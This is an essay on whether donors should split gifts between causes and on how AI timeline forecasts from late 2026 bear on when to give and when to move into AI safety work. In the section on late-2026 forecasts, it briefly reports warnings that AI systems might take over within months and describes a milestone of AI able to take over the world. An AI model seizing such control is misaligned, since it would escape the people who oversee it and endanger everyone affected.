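Suppose option A gives the world an even chance of being worth 10 or 20, and option B gives it an even chance of being worth 10 or 22. B is better for everyone affected, however cautious they are. But a donor who hates the thought of contributing nothing may prefer A because it guarantees a contribution of 10, whereas B might contribute nothing. If the donor's satisfaction grows with the square root of their contribution, their expected satisfaction is 3.2 under A and 2.3 under B.

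This preference also causes trouble when several people share it. In another of the paper's examples, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does some small harm. The risky one saves four lives or none, and if both men choose it, exactly one of them will succeed. Each man is afraid of being the one who saves nobody, so both choose the safe project. Together they save four lives and do two small harms. If both had chosen the risky project, they would have saved four lives without doing any harm.

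Greaves and colleagues conclude that people with this preference are not acting from pure benevolence, and suggest that many of them want their own lives to be meaningful. They do not call this wrong. Evie's $1,000 will almost certainly change nothing, and she would then understandably feel that the sacrifice was for nothing. In an experiment, the economist Clair Null attributed two-thirds of the splitting she saw to the satisfaction people get from giving, which suggests that other motives matter too.

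I think this argument against splitting succeeds for someone whose aim is to help others. Snowden reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. He thinks people may be averse to risk when their own welfare is at stake, but should maximise expected welfare when they choose for others. Buchak disagrees, but even on her view, a donor who cares about the total should look at all the money going to each cause, of which their own $1,000 is a tiny part.

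Evie could instead ignore probabilities below some threshold and give everything to the health charity. Greaves and colleagues reply that extinction may be quite likely, and that only her chance of being the person who prevents it is tiny. If each of a million donors had a separate one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction, their combined chance would be about one in a thousand. If they all dismissed their own chances as negligible, the group would lose that combined chance, which none of them thought negligible.

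### When the highest estimate is mostly error

Evie's estimate may also be wrong, and if so, it is probably too high. Suppose twenty charities all do exactly 1 unit of good per dollar, and an evaluator's estimates of them have random errors with a standard deviation of 3. On average, the highest of the twenty estimates will be about 6.6. A donor who picks that charity will be disappointed, even though the evaluator made no systematic mistake, because choosing the highest estimate tends to select the largest overestimate. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

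The remedy is to move each estimate towards what the donor would have expected before seeing it, and to move the noisy ones further. If both the true values and the errors follow a bell curve, the formula is:

adjusted value = prior mean + [prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)] × (estimate − prior mean)

Suppose the donor expects true values to have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. A speculative project has an estimated value of 10 with an error variance of 9. A well-studied project has an estimated value of 3 with an error variance of 0.25.

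| Project | Estimate | Error variance | Weight on the estimate | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative | 10 | 9 | 1 ÷ 10 = 0.1 | 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.9 |
| Well studied | 3 | 0.25 | 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8 | 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6 |

The speculative project looked more than three times as good before the adjustment but now ranks second. It would have needed an estimate above 17 to stay first. The adjusted values are still expected values, so Landsburg's reasoning applies to them as it did to the raw ones, and the whole gift should go to the well-studied project. Unreliable estimates should be corrected, but their unreliability doesn't justify splitting the gift.

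The result depends heavily on the prior variance, which was a made-up number. If the donor thinks true values vary widely, with a variance of 100 instead of 1, the speculative project has an adjusted value of 9.3 and the well-studied one stays at about 3. The curse alone can't settle how much to discount a very high estimate. People who favour AI safety can argue that the best projects really are many times better than ordinary ones, so such an estimate deserves less suspicion. Sceptics can answer that estimates for AI safety come from multiplying several guesses, so their error variance is far larger than 9.

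### Uncertainty about what counts as good

Donors may also be unsure what they should be trying to achieve. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, gave an example about chickens. Karnofsky (2016), in *Worldview Diversification (2016)*, put the cost of preventing the loss of one year of human life at about $100 through the Against Malaria Foundation. Campaigns to get hens out of cages spared over 200 hens per dollar. He roughly assumed that each hen gained two years that were 25% better, which came to a cent for the equivalent of a year of hen life. If a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a person's, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar, and if hens don't matter at all, they do none. (He thought that an adjustment for unreliable estimates would narrow the gap, but couldn't say by how much.)

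AI safety raises the same difficulty about future people. Suppose a donor is 60% confident that only people alive today count and 40% confident that future people count equally. If only people alive today count, $1,000 does 10 units of good when spent on fighting malaria and 2 when spent on AI safety. If future people count equally, it does 10 units when spent on fighting malaria and 1,000 when spent on AI safety.

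One method, called maximising expected choiceworthiness, is to weight a gift's value under each moral view by the probability of that view, add up the results and choose the gift with the highest total. The malaria gift is worth 10 units and the AI safety gift is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 401.2, so the donor should give everything to AI safety. Even with only 1% credence in the future-counting view, the AI safety gift is worth about 12, which is still more than the malaria gift. A donor who uses this method accepts the whole one-cause argument, and moral uncertainty only affects which cause they choose.

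But the method requires an exchange rate between the two views. The figure of 1,000 assumes that a unit of good means the same thing on both, and nothing in either view determines whether it does. Dividing all the future-counting view's figures by 200 puts the malaria gift ahead by about 6 units to 3. Someone who thinks no exchange rate is correct rejects the assumption that all good can be measured on one scale.

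Bostrom and Ord suggested imagining a moral parliament instead. Each view gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain over what to do. Suppose for simplicity that each group of delegates cares only about its own cause. One way to model the bargain is to score how well each view does under a budget, raise each score to the power of that view's share of the seats, multiply the results, and choose the budget with the highest product. If malaria has 60% of the seats and AI safety has 40%, a $5,000 budget gives $3,000 to malaria and $2,000 to AI safety. This method needs no exchange rate between the views' units, because multiplying one view's units by a thousand multiplies every budget's product by the same factor and leaves the ranking of budgets unchanged.

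This does justify splitting, whether the gift is $50 or $50 million. I think it is a small donor's best reason to divide money between AI safety and global health. But delegates can also agree to fund a single cause. Suppose pandemic preparedness is 80% as good as malaria work on the present-only view and 80% as good as AI safety on the other. Both groups would rather put the entire budget there than accept the 60–40 split, which gives them only 60% and 40% of what they want. They might also trade across decisions, with one group directing all the donations and the other choosing the donor's career.

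The parliament also has awkward features. The result depends on what the delegates expect to happen if they can't agree, which the donor has to make up. The present-only view's delegates also keep control of $3,000 even if the other view's delegates think moving it would do a hundred times as much good. People who favour expected choiceworthiness see that as a serious moral mistake, while people who favour the parliament think it prevents a view the donor thinks is probably false from taking over merely because it assigns large values to outcomes.

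### Worldview diversification for a foundation and for one person

Open Philanthropy put significant resources behind each worldview it found highly plausible, a practice Karnofsky called worldview diversification. By "worldview" he meant a set of debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving, such as helping the global poor or reducing catastrophic risks. He accepted much of the argument for funding a single cause, and wrote that the organisation aimed to be risk neutral.

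His main reason for splitting was the size of the budget. For causes such as farm animal welfare or the risks of advanced AI, he guessed that, beyond tens of millions of dollars a year, giving ten times as much would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and one share of the budget does 5 units of good in the best worldview and 1 unit in each of the others. Putting all ten shares into the best worldview does 10 units of good, twice as much as one share does there. Giving one share to each worldview does 5 + 9 = 14 units.

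An uneven division would be better, however. If the same rate of diminishing returns held at every level of funding, the foundation should give the best worldview about 53% of the money and each of the others about 5%, for a total of nearly 16 units. Karnofsky left open how to divide the money, but warned that if one worldview's opportunities are orders of magnitude better, the difference probably outweighs diminishing returns.

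A donor with $5,000 gets none of this benefit, because a gift that small hardly changes how much good the next dollar does. If the best cause still does five times as much good per dollar as the others at its current level of funding, each $500 moved from it to another cause does only a fifth as much good.

Karnofsky also imagined people with different values making an agreement before they know how rich each of them will be. They might agree that anyone who ends up with vastly more money than the rest should give some of it to the causes that matter most to the others. The rich person would lose perhaps half of what they could have achieved by their own standards, but everyone else would gain enormously. Such an agreement would oblige a billionaire to give something to the others' causes, but a donor with an ordinary salary would owe very little, because it only concerns people with outsized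 resources. *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2018) proposed dividing capital into buckets for different worldviews, and included "fairness agreements" as a consideration alongside the credence in each worldview and the total value at stake.

Some of his other reasons hardly apply to individuals. A foundation that works in many causes builds up expert staff in each, so it can expand quickly if it changes its mind. It can also be useful to other donors whose best guesses differ from its own. A private donor has no staff to build up and can usually switch causes within a month by changing a bank transfer.

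Karnofsky's doubt about his own reasoning does carry over to small donors. He thought that if he reflected more intelligently on the same information, any of several worldviews might look best to him, partly because thoughtful people who knew the arguments for each one still rejected it. He therefore put them in roughly the same range of expected value. A small donor who agrees with him would lose little by splitting, but would also gain little. They still have to choose among options of similar value, and splitting is only one acceptable way to do so.

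### Gifts that teach the donor something

Landsburg's argument is about a single decision, but most donors give year after year. The EA Forum's *Philanthropic diversification* lists, as one reason for splitting, that an active donor to several charities may find it easier to get information about each. The return on a small gift can be very large if that information changes later decisions.

Suppose a donor plans to give $5,000 a year for ten years. Charity A does 10 units of good per $1,000. Charity B has a 20% chance of doing 20 units per $1,000 and an 80% chance of doing 5, so its expected value is 8. Giving $100 to B instead of A this year loses 0.2 units in expectation. If that gift reveals how good B is, there is a 20% chance that the donor will switch to B and gain 10 units per $1,000 on the remaining $45,000. The expected gain is 90 units, 450 times the expected loss.

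The weak point in the argument for splitting gifts to gain information is its assumption that donors must give to a charity to learn about it. Most charities publish their accounts and results and will answer emails from non-donors. Where a gift does provide information, a token amount is usually enough, so the donor should still give about 98% of the money to one charity.

New evidence, like Salmon's earthquake, changes which single cause is best, but that is no reason to split gifts either. A donor who switches from mosquito nets to AI safety after four years may still have given to only one cause each year.

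Motivation is a better reason for some people to split. Snowden (2015), in *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences*, rejected risk aversion for a single altruistic choice, but thought short-term caution might be a reasonable way for donors to protect their willingness to give later. Suppose a donor who splits has a 2% chance of giving up after each annual gift, while one who gives everything to a single uncertain cause has a 5% chance. Over twenty years, the first would make an average of 16.6 gifts and the second 12.8. Splitting would then do more good overall as long as it reduced the good done per dollar by less than about 23%.

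Donors can test this argument against their own history. Someone who has funded speculative research for ten years without getting discouraged doesn't need to split their gifts to keep giving. And if AI safety is ten times as good as the alternative, moving half the money to the alternative reduces the good done by about 45%. This difference in quitting rates is too small to make up for that loss.

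### Donors who reason alike

A single $5,000 gift may be too small to fully fund a charity's best projects, but a thousand such gifts total $5 million. Suppose the best charity can use $2 million well and the runner-up can use $3 million. If a thousand donors read the same recommendation at the same time and all give to the best charity, $3 million will fund worse work than the runner-up would have done with it.

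A donor who worries about this rejects the assumption that total funding stays fixed while they decide. If the other donors do reason the same way, it makes more sense to ask what all of them should do. One good answer is for each donor to give $2,000 to the best charity and $3,000 to the runner-up.

In most cases donors can solve the problem without splitting. Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity* describes people giving to the best charity until it has no room for more funding, then to the next. This works if they give at different times and the charities report how much they have raised. Donors who must give at the same time could each use a random number to pick one charity, with a 40% chance of picking the best and a 60% chance of picking the runner-up. Across a thousand people giving $5 million in total, the amount each charity receives would typically miss its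 target by only about $77,000. Splitting is slightly more exact and easier to explain.

### When nobody knows whether a gift helps or harms

Hilary Greaves has raised a harder problem, which philosophers call cluelessness. Almost any action has effects that nobody can foresee. A donor who stops to fill in a form may catch a later bus, and over the centuries this might change who meets whom and who is born. Such effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they give the donor no reason to act differently. But in an interview with 80,000 Hours, Greaves argued that people can't dismiss unforeseeable effects when there are systematic reasons to expect an action to make things better or worse. Her example was faster economic growth. There are complex arguments on both sides, and the right decision depends on probabilities that are unclear.

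AI safety research is one such case, because it may also speed up AI development. Researchers worried about safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI then used the method to make ChatGPT more useful, and ChatGPT's success drew a lot of money into the industry. Critics say such work brings dangerous systems closer. Defenders reply that companies would have found another way to make their models useful, and that a method for making AI follow instructions is worth having before the models become more powerful.

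Faster AI development leaves less time to solve safety problems, but it might help if slower development would let reckless companies or governments catch up with a careful one. Suppose that $1,000 of safety research has a direct benefit of 1 unit but also speeds up development, and that the donor can say only that the value of the speed-up, *v*, lies between −4 and +4. The gift is then worth 1 + *v*, which could be anything from −3 to 5.

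A donor who insists on a single best guess might take the middle of the range and value the gift at 1. Others will think they don't know enough to justify any single number. Buchak discusses a rule for these donors, which scores a gift by a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected values. A donor who puts three-quarters of the weight on the lowest value would score the research gift at −1 and so would rather keep the money.

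Now suppose that $1,000 given to a campaign to slow AI down also has a direct benefit of 1 unit, perhaps because it informs politicians. Suppose too that it slows AI by as much as the research speeds it up. This gift is worth 1 − *v*, which also ranges from −3 to 5, so the same donor would score it at −1 too. But giving $500 to each is worth exactly 1 unit whatever *v* is, because the effects on speed cancel out, so a donor who would refuse to fund either project alone should be glad to fund both.

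This hedge is a real argument for splitting, and it matches a condition that Buchak states for donors who dislike unknown probabilities. Splitting helps them when the probabilities constrain each other, so that whatever would make one gift look bad would make the other look good. Otherwise, combining two doubtful gifts doesn't reduce the doubt. AI safety and malaria nets mostly lack this relationship, so dividing money between them wouldn't provide the same protection. The hedge also requires the two effects on speed to be about the same size, and nobody has measured either well.

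Greaves and colleagues give an example that weakens the argument further. Two people bet on the next ball drawn from an urn that contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. One bet saves lives if the ball is black, and the other saves the same number if it is red, so each bet is uncertain but together they are certain to save that number. Similarly, if other people are already funding safety research that may speed up AI, a cautious donor can give the whole $1,000 to the campaign to slow AI down, and the combined giving is better balanced than if that donor had split. This again favours giving to a single option, chosen based on where others have given.

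Cluelessness about AI safety doesn't automatically favour global health either. Saving a child's life affects population, economic growth and politics for generations, and growth may bring advanced AI sooner. Greaves and colleagues think the far-future effects of global health work are at least as unclear as those of reducing existential risk, and plausibly more so. The short-term effects can also be unclear. CEPPA's *Risky Giving* argues that for very many charities working on extreme poverty, it is extremely unclear whether a donation prevents more harm than it causes.

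A donor can still prefer malaria nets because trials have measured their effects over a few years, if the donor is willing to leave out later effects that nobody can estimate. That policy is coherent, and under it the whole gift should go to nets. But the donor must then also leave out the later effects of AI safety work, including the future generations it might save, and judge it only by what it does for people alive in the next few years.

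## How shorter timelines change when to give and when to switch jobs

Donors who have chosen a cause must also decide when to give. Landsburg's argument compares charities at a single moment, so it doesn't settle whether to give $10,000 today or invest it until 2036. Workers face a similar choice between taking a job now and spending years preparing for a better one. Both decisions depend on how long donations and work will remain useful, and forecasters disagree about that by decades.

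### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published an investigation into how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration.

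Many people shortened their timelines in response. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, warned that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, also moved its dates earlier. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi agreed that timelines should shorten. But he put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project did, and worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

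In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam drew the opposite lesson from data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their daily work. The tasks that AI can finish there are much shorter than forecasts based on benchmarks imply, and at OpenAI the gap widened between June and October. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, because the company hadn't released comparable figures. METR's finding and Naam's could both be right, since they come mostly from different companies, and METR measured the overall pace of progress while Naam measured the length of task that AI can handle.

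The forecasts below differ widely. Toby Ord collected three of them for Forethought earlier in 2026, before METR's investigation. The figures for Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, come from *Timelines to what? A proposal*, a post in the newsletter Multiplier whose author largely defers to him.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030, with an 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
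| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research and development | 25% by September 2028, 50% by March 2031 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if it wanted to, and that doubles the rate of scientific progress | Median 2038 |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

Some of the gap between 2030 and 2045 exists because people are forecasting different milestones. But each person is also very unsure. Kokotajlo's distribution gives a 28% chance of transformative AI before the current US presidential term ends, 35% in the next term, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. Someone who planned only for the next term because it is the most likely would be wrong about two times in three. Ord kept his 2038 median in an August interview with 80,000 Hours, but he couldn't rule out a timeline of nine months (Wiblin, 2026, *Toby Ord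 on where AGI timelines go wrong*).

Forecasts have mostly moved earlier over the past few years. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average expected time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. But forecasts have also moved later at times. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives by early 2028 (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*). That December it released a new model that accounted for power shortages, slow data-centre construction and limited chip supply, and gave dates about four years later. Isshiki (2026), *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* ("Will AGI come in 2031 and superintelligence in 2034?"), gives the model's central estimates as May 2031 for AI that writes software almost unaided and July 2034 for superintelligence. Within a year of releasing that model, the project moved its dates earlier again.

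Someone who dropped a three-year training plan in April 2025 because of AI 2027 might have resumed it that December and wanted to drop it again in November 2026. A plan that takes years to produce results has to make sense across the whole range of forecast dates, because the headline forecast is likely to change several times before the plan is complete.

### Giving now or investing to give later

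A donor who invests $10,000 at 5% a year after inflation has about $12,800 after five years. The economist Philip Trammell is the best-known advocate of investing now to give more later, which is called patient philanthropy. Markets pay people to wait because most people would rather have things now. A donor who cares as much about people in 2050 as about people today can earn that return without compromising their values.

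AI timelines add a risk that the money will arrive after the decisive events. The value of giving in *t* years, compared with giving the same money today, is

V(t) = (1 + r)^t × S(t) × q(t)

where r is the yearly return, S(t) is the chance that the gift can still make a difference after *t* years, and q(t) is how much good a dollar does then compared with now. The donor should wait if V is more than 1. If q stays at 1, so that opportunities get neither better nor worse, the results for a five-year wait are:

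| Chance that the gift comes too late | Value of waiting at a 5% return | Return needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.02 | 4.6% |
| 35% | 0.83 | 9.0% |
| 50% | 0.64 | 14.9% |
| 70% | 0.38 | 27.2% |

Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a donor who shares his view is almost indifferent between giving now and waiting. Greenblatt's forecast reaches 50% in under five years. A donor who accepts that forecast, and who thinks gifts are useless once transformative AI arrives, would need to expect investment returns of about 15% a year to justify waiting.

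For Ord's donor, the decision depends on whether giving opportunities will get better or worse. They might get worse because governments will set rules that are hard to change later and other funders may fund the best projects first. If a dollar does 20% less good in five years, the value of waiting falls from 1.02 to 0.82. Opportunities might also improve, since researchers may learn which safety methods work, or a good organisation that doesn't exist yet may need money in 2030. A donor who sees a 50% chance of being too late should still wait if a dollar would do at least 57% more good by then. An improvement that large is conceivable for a donor who can find nothing worth funding today.

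In 2022 Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer modelled the same trade-off for the AI safety field as a whole and concluded that it should probably be spending more now.

The least certain assumption in this kind of calculation is that money becomes worthless once AI reaches the milestone. According to Multiplier, Greenblatt places only about 15% of the importance of AI decisions before 2029 and 40% after 2036, which is well past his median for automated AI research. If a late gift keeps half its value, the donor with a 50% chance of missing the milestone gets 0.96 from waiting, close to break-even. If it keeps a quarter, they get 0.80.

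Investment returns may also be highest when AI arrives soonest. A donor who owns shares in chip makers could have several times as much money if AI advances quickly, which is also when they think the money matters most. But they would have to sell early enough for a charity to hire people and finish the work. If the shares triple in price only six months before the decisive events, the gains may fund very little.

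Staff at AI companies may hold shares worth millions that they can't sell until the company goes public. Leicht, in *The Flood*, expected many employees who care about AI safety to become very rich within months, and doubted that they would find good ways to spend the money on American politics. Only a handful of advocacy groups were in a position to use it, and the new donors could overfund those few and provoke a backlash, or hold off altogether. Leicht wanted people to build a wider range of organisations before the money came, which is a reason for donors with cash to give before donors with shares can. Employees who also have ordinary savings can give those now and rebuild them after selling their shares, if they can afford the risk that the shares fall.

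The question is sharper for money in a retirement account. Suppose a donor would lose 25% to taxes and penalties by withdrawing now but nothing by waiting ten years. Giving now is worth 0.75 times the current balance. At 5% a year, the balance would grow by 63% over the ten years. On Kokotajlo's distribution, there is only a 24% chance that the money would still come before transformative AI, so waiting is worth 0.39 times the current balance and the donor should withdraw. On Ord's, the chance is a little over half, so waiting is worth at least 0.81 times the current balance and the donor should wait. But this calculation assumes that all the money would go to charity, and a donor who empties the account and turns out to be wrong about AI will also have to fund their own retirement.

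### Taking a job now or training first

Careers involve the same trade-off, except that skills usually grow faster than investments. For example, someone might think useful work on AI risk has a 30% chance of ending in 2 years, a 40% chance of ending in 8 and a 30% chance of ending in 25. They can start now and do 1 unit of good a year, or train for 3 years and then do 2 units a year.

| Choice | Ends in 2 years (30%) | Ends in 8 years (40%) | Ends in 25 years (30%) | Expected units |
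|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 2 | 8 | 25 | 11.3 |
| Train for three years | 0 | 10 | 44 | 17.2 |

Training is better than starting now by a wide margin, even though it has a 30% chance of achieving nothing. Starting now would be better only if a year of work in the 2-year case were worth about 11 times as much as a year in the other cases.

If the chances are instead 60%, 30% and 10%, training still produces more when all years count equally (7.4 units against 6.1), but the break-even multiplier falls from 11 to about 2. Someone who thinks work in the shortest case is worth three times as much should therefore train under the earlier probabilities but start work immediately under the new ones. A timeline update can change a career decision even if the person values urgent work the same as before.

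These results depend heavily on the 25-year case, which supplies 13.2 of the 17.2 units for training. If a year of work in that case is worth only a third as much, perhaps because many more people will have joined the field, the break-even multiplier drops from 11 to 4.5. The results also depend on how much training raises yearly output. The example assumes 100%, but with the original chances and no multiplier, any increase above 31% makes training worth the three years.

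The example also assumes that the person who starts now never improves. Suppose instead that they learn on the job and reach 2 units a year after six years, half as fast as through training. Starting now then yields 17.8 units and beats training without any multiplier. The two paths are equal in the 8-year and 25-year cases, and in the 2-year case only the person at work achieves anything. So a software engineer who could learn AI safety testing on the job probably shouldn't take three years out to study it first. Someone whose intended job requires a qualification doesn't have that option.

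This helps to explain a claim in *The Game Board has been Flipped*, a January 2025 call for people to rethink their plans. The piece suggests that even a 30% chance of AGI in under four years could make short timelines a top priority, because preparing for them often does little harm if timelines turn out to be longer. That is right for people who can learn on the job, but 30% isn't enough without a large multiplier for someone who would have to give up three years of valuable training.

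Multiplier works through a more realistic case, a master's degree in public policy that runs from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree makes its holder 40% more effective from graduation until the end of 2036. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the median date in the example, a person achieves the same amount with or without the degree, because seven years of ordinary work equal five years at 1.4 times the output.

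The calculation changes when the student spreads the importance of AI decisions over time, as Greenblatt does, with 15% before 2029 and 45% from 2029 to 2036. By studying, the student misses the first 15 points but gains 40% of the next 45, which is 18, so the degree is the better choice. But if work before 2029 has three times as much leverage, the student loses 45 points for the same gain of 18 and should go straight to work. Any multiplier above 1.2 is enough to change the answer. *Multiplier* takes the figure of three from answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey and warns that it might be totally wrong.

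One reason for a high multiplier is that the problem is more neglected if AI comes soon. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, adds that a near future is easier to plan for, because the leading companies and methods will probably be ones that exist today. He also argues that someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely overall may expect most of the danger to come from unusually fast scenarios, where nobody is ready. And people who plan for fast AI can switch to longer plans if it turns out to be slow, but those who spend years preparing can't get that time back if AI arrives before they finish.

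Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that this doesn't settle the matter. Building an AI safety community in China, for example, will probably take a long time, and China's attitude to safety is more likely to matter if AI comes late. Some of this work has to start now to be ready in ten years, so people can't put it all off until they know they have time.

Ord's own career gives him reasons to agree. He hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close. The book came out in time, and he now meets people who work on the largest risks because they read it. He reckons that a new book would take about five years to have an effect, so a one-in-five chance of being too late reduces its expected value by only 20%. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it will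 still be their best option about half the time after they allow for AI timelines. Ord's examples come from long projects that succeeded, and people whose books had no influence would probably choose different ones. But the arithmetic doesn't depend on his success, and a 20% discount is small compared with the usual difference between a person's best and second-best options.

### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

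80,000 Hours had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016 but still advised people across many causes. In 2025 it decided to focus its active effort on helping the transition to AGI go well. Its announcement (80,000 Hours, 2025) cited the plausibility of AGI by 2030 and a window of opportunity before laws and norms settled. The organisation kept its older articles online but planned little or no new research into careers unrelated to AI. It said this would leave other causes more neglected and called the decision a bet that might fail. It still didn't think everyone trying to maximise their impact should work on AI.

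A commenter named Rocky objected that a careers service that had spent thirteen years improving and earning public trust would be very hard to replace, and wanted 80,000 Hours to launch the AI work under a separate name. Rocky also argued that the shift could be a mistake even for people who expected AGI within five years. Rocky's reasons were that specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics would need to do their best work during that time, whether or not they believed the forecasts, and that if catastrophe was close, somebody should still reduce suffering in the remaining years.

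80,000 Hours replied that the real question was how to use the staff and website it already had, and that the site didn't reflect the urgency its staff felt. It agreed that nuclear and biological risks remained important. That is a fair answer about one organisation's priorities, but the problem Rocky described remains. A student who would be excellent at preventing pandemics and has no interest in AI now gets less help than a similar student did in 2024.

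80,000 Hours later lengthened the forecast behind the decision. After January 2026, it changed "AGI by 2030" to "AGI within the next decade" in the website version of its announcement, *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). It explained in a footnote that it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, but gave neither period more than a 50% chance. The strategy stayed the same, which seems reasonable because a service that recruits people into AI safety is useful in either period.

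In May 2026 Benjamin Todd, the organisation's co-founder, recommended planning for several timelines at once. In the interview, which Qureshi (2026) conducted, he described three scenarios:

- AI companies build an automated AI researcher within a couple of years, and AGI follows between 2028 and 2030.
- Bottlenecks delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s.
- Today's methods run out or become too expensive, and progress stalls, possibly for several decades.

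Todd thought people with established careers could focus on the fastest scenario, because they would gain less from further training. College students might not graduate before 2029. They could have more influence in the early or mid-2030s, since someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. He suggested that most people compromise by planning for a date slightly later than the fastest scenario.

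He told 80,000 Hours that the best year to aim for is where a person's rising ability to help crosses the falling leverage of work on AI. More exactly, it is the year when the yearly percentage gain in ability has slowed to match the yearly percentage loss of leverage. If a student becomes 30% more useful each year while each unit of work loses 15% of its value, another year of preparation multiplies their impact by 1.3 × 0.85, or about 1.1, so they should go on preparing. Once they improve by only 10% a year, the product is 0.94 and they should stop. (The chance that AI arrives in the meantime belongs in the loss of leverage.)

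### The appeal to apply before Christmas

Six months later the advice was much more urgent. In *We need you — yes, you — to pivot to work on AI safety* (30 November 2026), Rodriguez asked people who could work on AI safety to make a plan that week and aim to apply for several jobs before Christmas. She had previously answered cautiously when friends asked whether to switch, because many were already saving children's lives or sparing animals from cruelty, but now she asked them to stop that work. She thought humanity could pass a point of no return within 12 to 18 months, though she accepted that there might be more time.

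Rodriguez drew on advice from Claire Zabel, who leads work on short-timeline projects at the funder Coefficient Giving. Zabel thought most people should try to influence AI companies, influence policy that can move very fast, or do safety research that produces useful results quickly. Rodriguez disclosed that Coefficient Giving is one of the largest funders of 80,000 Hours and funds some of the groups she recommended.

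Zabel also calculated the cost of delay. If only a year remains and switching takes three months, a person has nine useful months. Waiting one month leaves eight, which is a loss of 11%. The percentage falls quickly as the window gets longer:

| Time remaining | Useful months after a three-month switch | Loss from a one-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9 | 11% |
| 2 years | 21 | 5% |
| 5 years | 57 | 1.8% |
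| 10 years | 117 | 0.9% |

The 11% loss applies only if we get just one year, but Rodriguez addressed people who believe we might get only one. Someone who gives a 20% chance to one year and an 80% chance to ten expects about 95 useful months and loses about 1% of them by waiting. Counting each month in the one-year case as ten times as valuable as a month in the ten-year case raises the loss to only 2.5%.

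That still doesn't justify waiting to apply. A few applications take some evenings, and an applicant can turn down any offer. Saving those evenings isn't worth giving up even 1% of one's future impact. The deadline makes much more sense for applying than for resigning. A nurse who runs a vaccination programme loses little by sending applications in December, but if she leaves, people may die who would otherwise have lived. Rodriguez told such people that they could return to their old work if humanity got through this, but by then someone else may have the post, or the programme may have closed.

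Switching jobs in three months is optimistic for some readers. Todd said people could move into operations, communications or policy roles within a couple of months, even without a background in AI. But Rodriguez said that safety organisations want people who already understand the field and can direct their own work, and that her colleagues fairly often see people drop out once they realise how much effort switching takes. If switching takes nine months, a person has three useful months in a one-year window, and loses a third of them by delaying a month. If it takes a year, they have no useful months in that window and should plan for a longer one.

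Zvi sensibly suggested rejecting any plan that would take too long if the crucial events came in 2027, and any plan that would fail, with no fallback, if they came later. A policy analyst who takes an AI job that she would still value in 2032 avoids both problems. Someone who borrows heavily to work unpaid through 2027 has no fallback if the events come later.

### How a call from 2018 has held up

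Urgent calls to work on AI predate ChatGPT. In *“Taking AI Risk Seriously” (thoughts by Critch)*, Raemon put AGI roughly ten to thirty years away. Paraphrasing Critch, he writes that "we may only have 10 years left" and recommends spending money to save time, on taxis, food delivery and personal assistants.

Nearly nine years later, the forecast looks reasonable. All four medians in the table of forecasts above fall within thirty years of 2018, and three fall within twenty. Kokotajlo considers 2028, ten years from 2018, possible but unlikely. Raemon admitted that he had little evidence of his own for the dates. A "somewhat embarrassing chunk" of his estimate came from what smart people he respected seemed to think, and he saw a decent chance that they were all copying one another. The same warning applies to the updates of November 2026, when a single investigation changed many people's views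 at once.

Critch's advice to quit a job and live on savings while studying was less reckless than it sounds, because he meant it only for people who could direct their own learning and weren't in the middle of something comparably important, and he expected the study to take six months to two years. Anyone who started in early 2018 would have been ready by 2020, before most of the public had heard of AI existential risk.

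Longer training would also have finished in time. In the career example, eight years produce 8 units of work for someone who starts immediately and 10 for someone who trains for three years first. Someone who refused to train in 2018 because only ten years might remain would by now have achieved less than someone who trained, if the training really doubled their output. Todd gives a similar example from 2015 and 2016, when 80,000 Hours issued a small call to action on AI. He almost wishes he had followed it himself, because people who did are now often senior in nonprofits, safety teams and governments. He is describing those who stayed and succeeded, so his remark doesn't show how well the advice worked for everyone who took it.

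Raemon's advice about pace has held up best. The idea that the world was burning had once made him more and more miserable for three years, and he had seen the same happen to others. He told readers to treat ten or twenty years as a marathon, because they would achieve less if they raced for six months and then collapsed. He allowed that a time might come for a final sprint, at a pace nobody could keep up for long. Rodriguez thinks that time may have come, and has decided to give 2027 everything she has. Anyone who joins her at that pace would benefit from deciding beforehand what they will do in 2028 if there is still work to be done.

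## Accounts by donors who changed where they give

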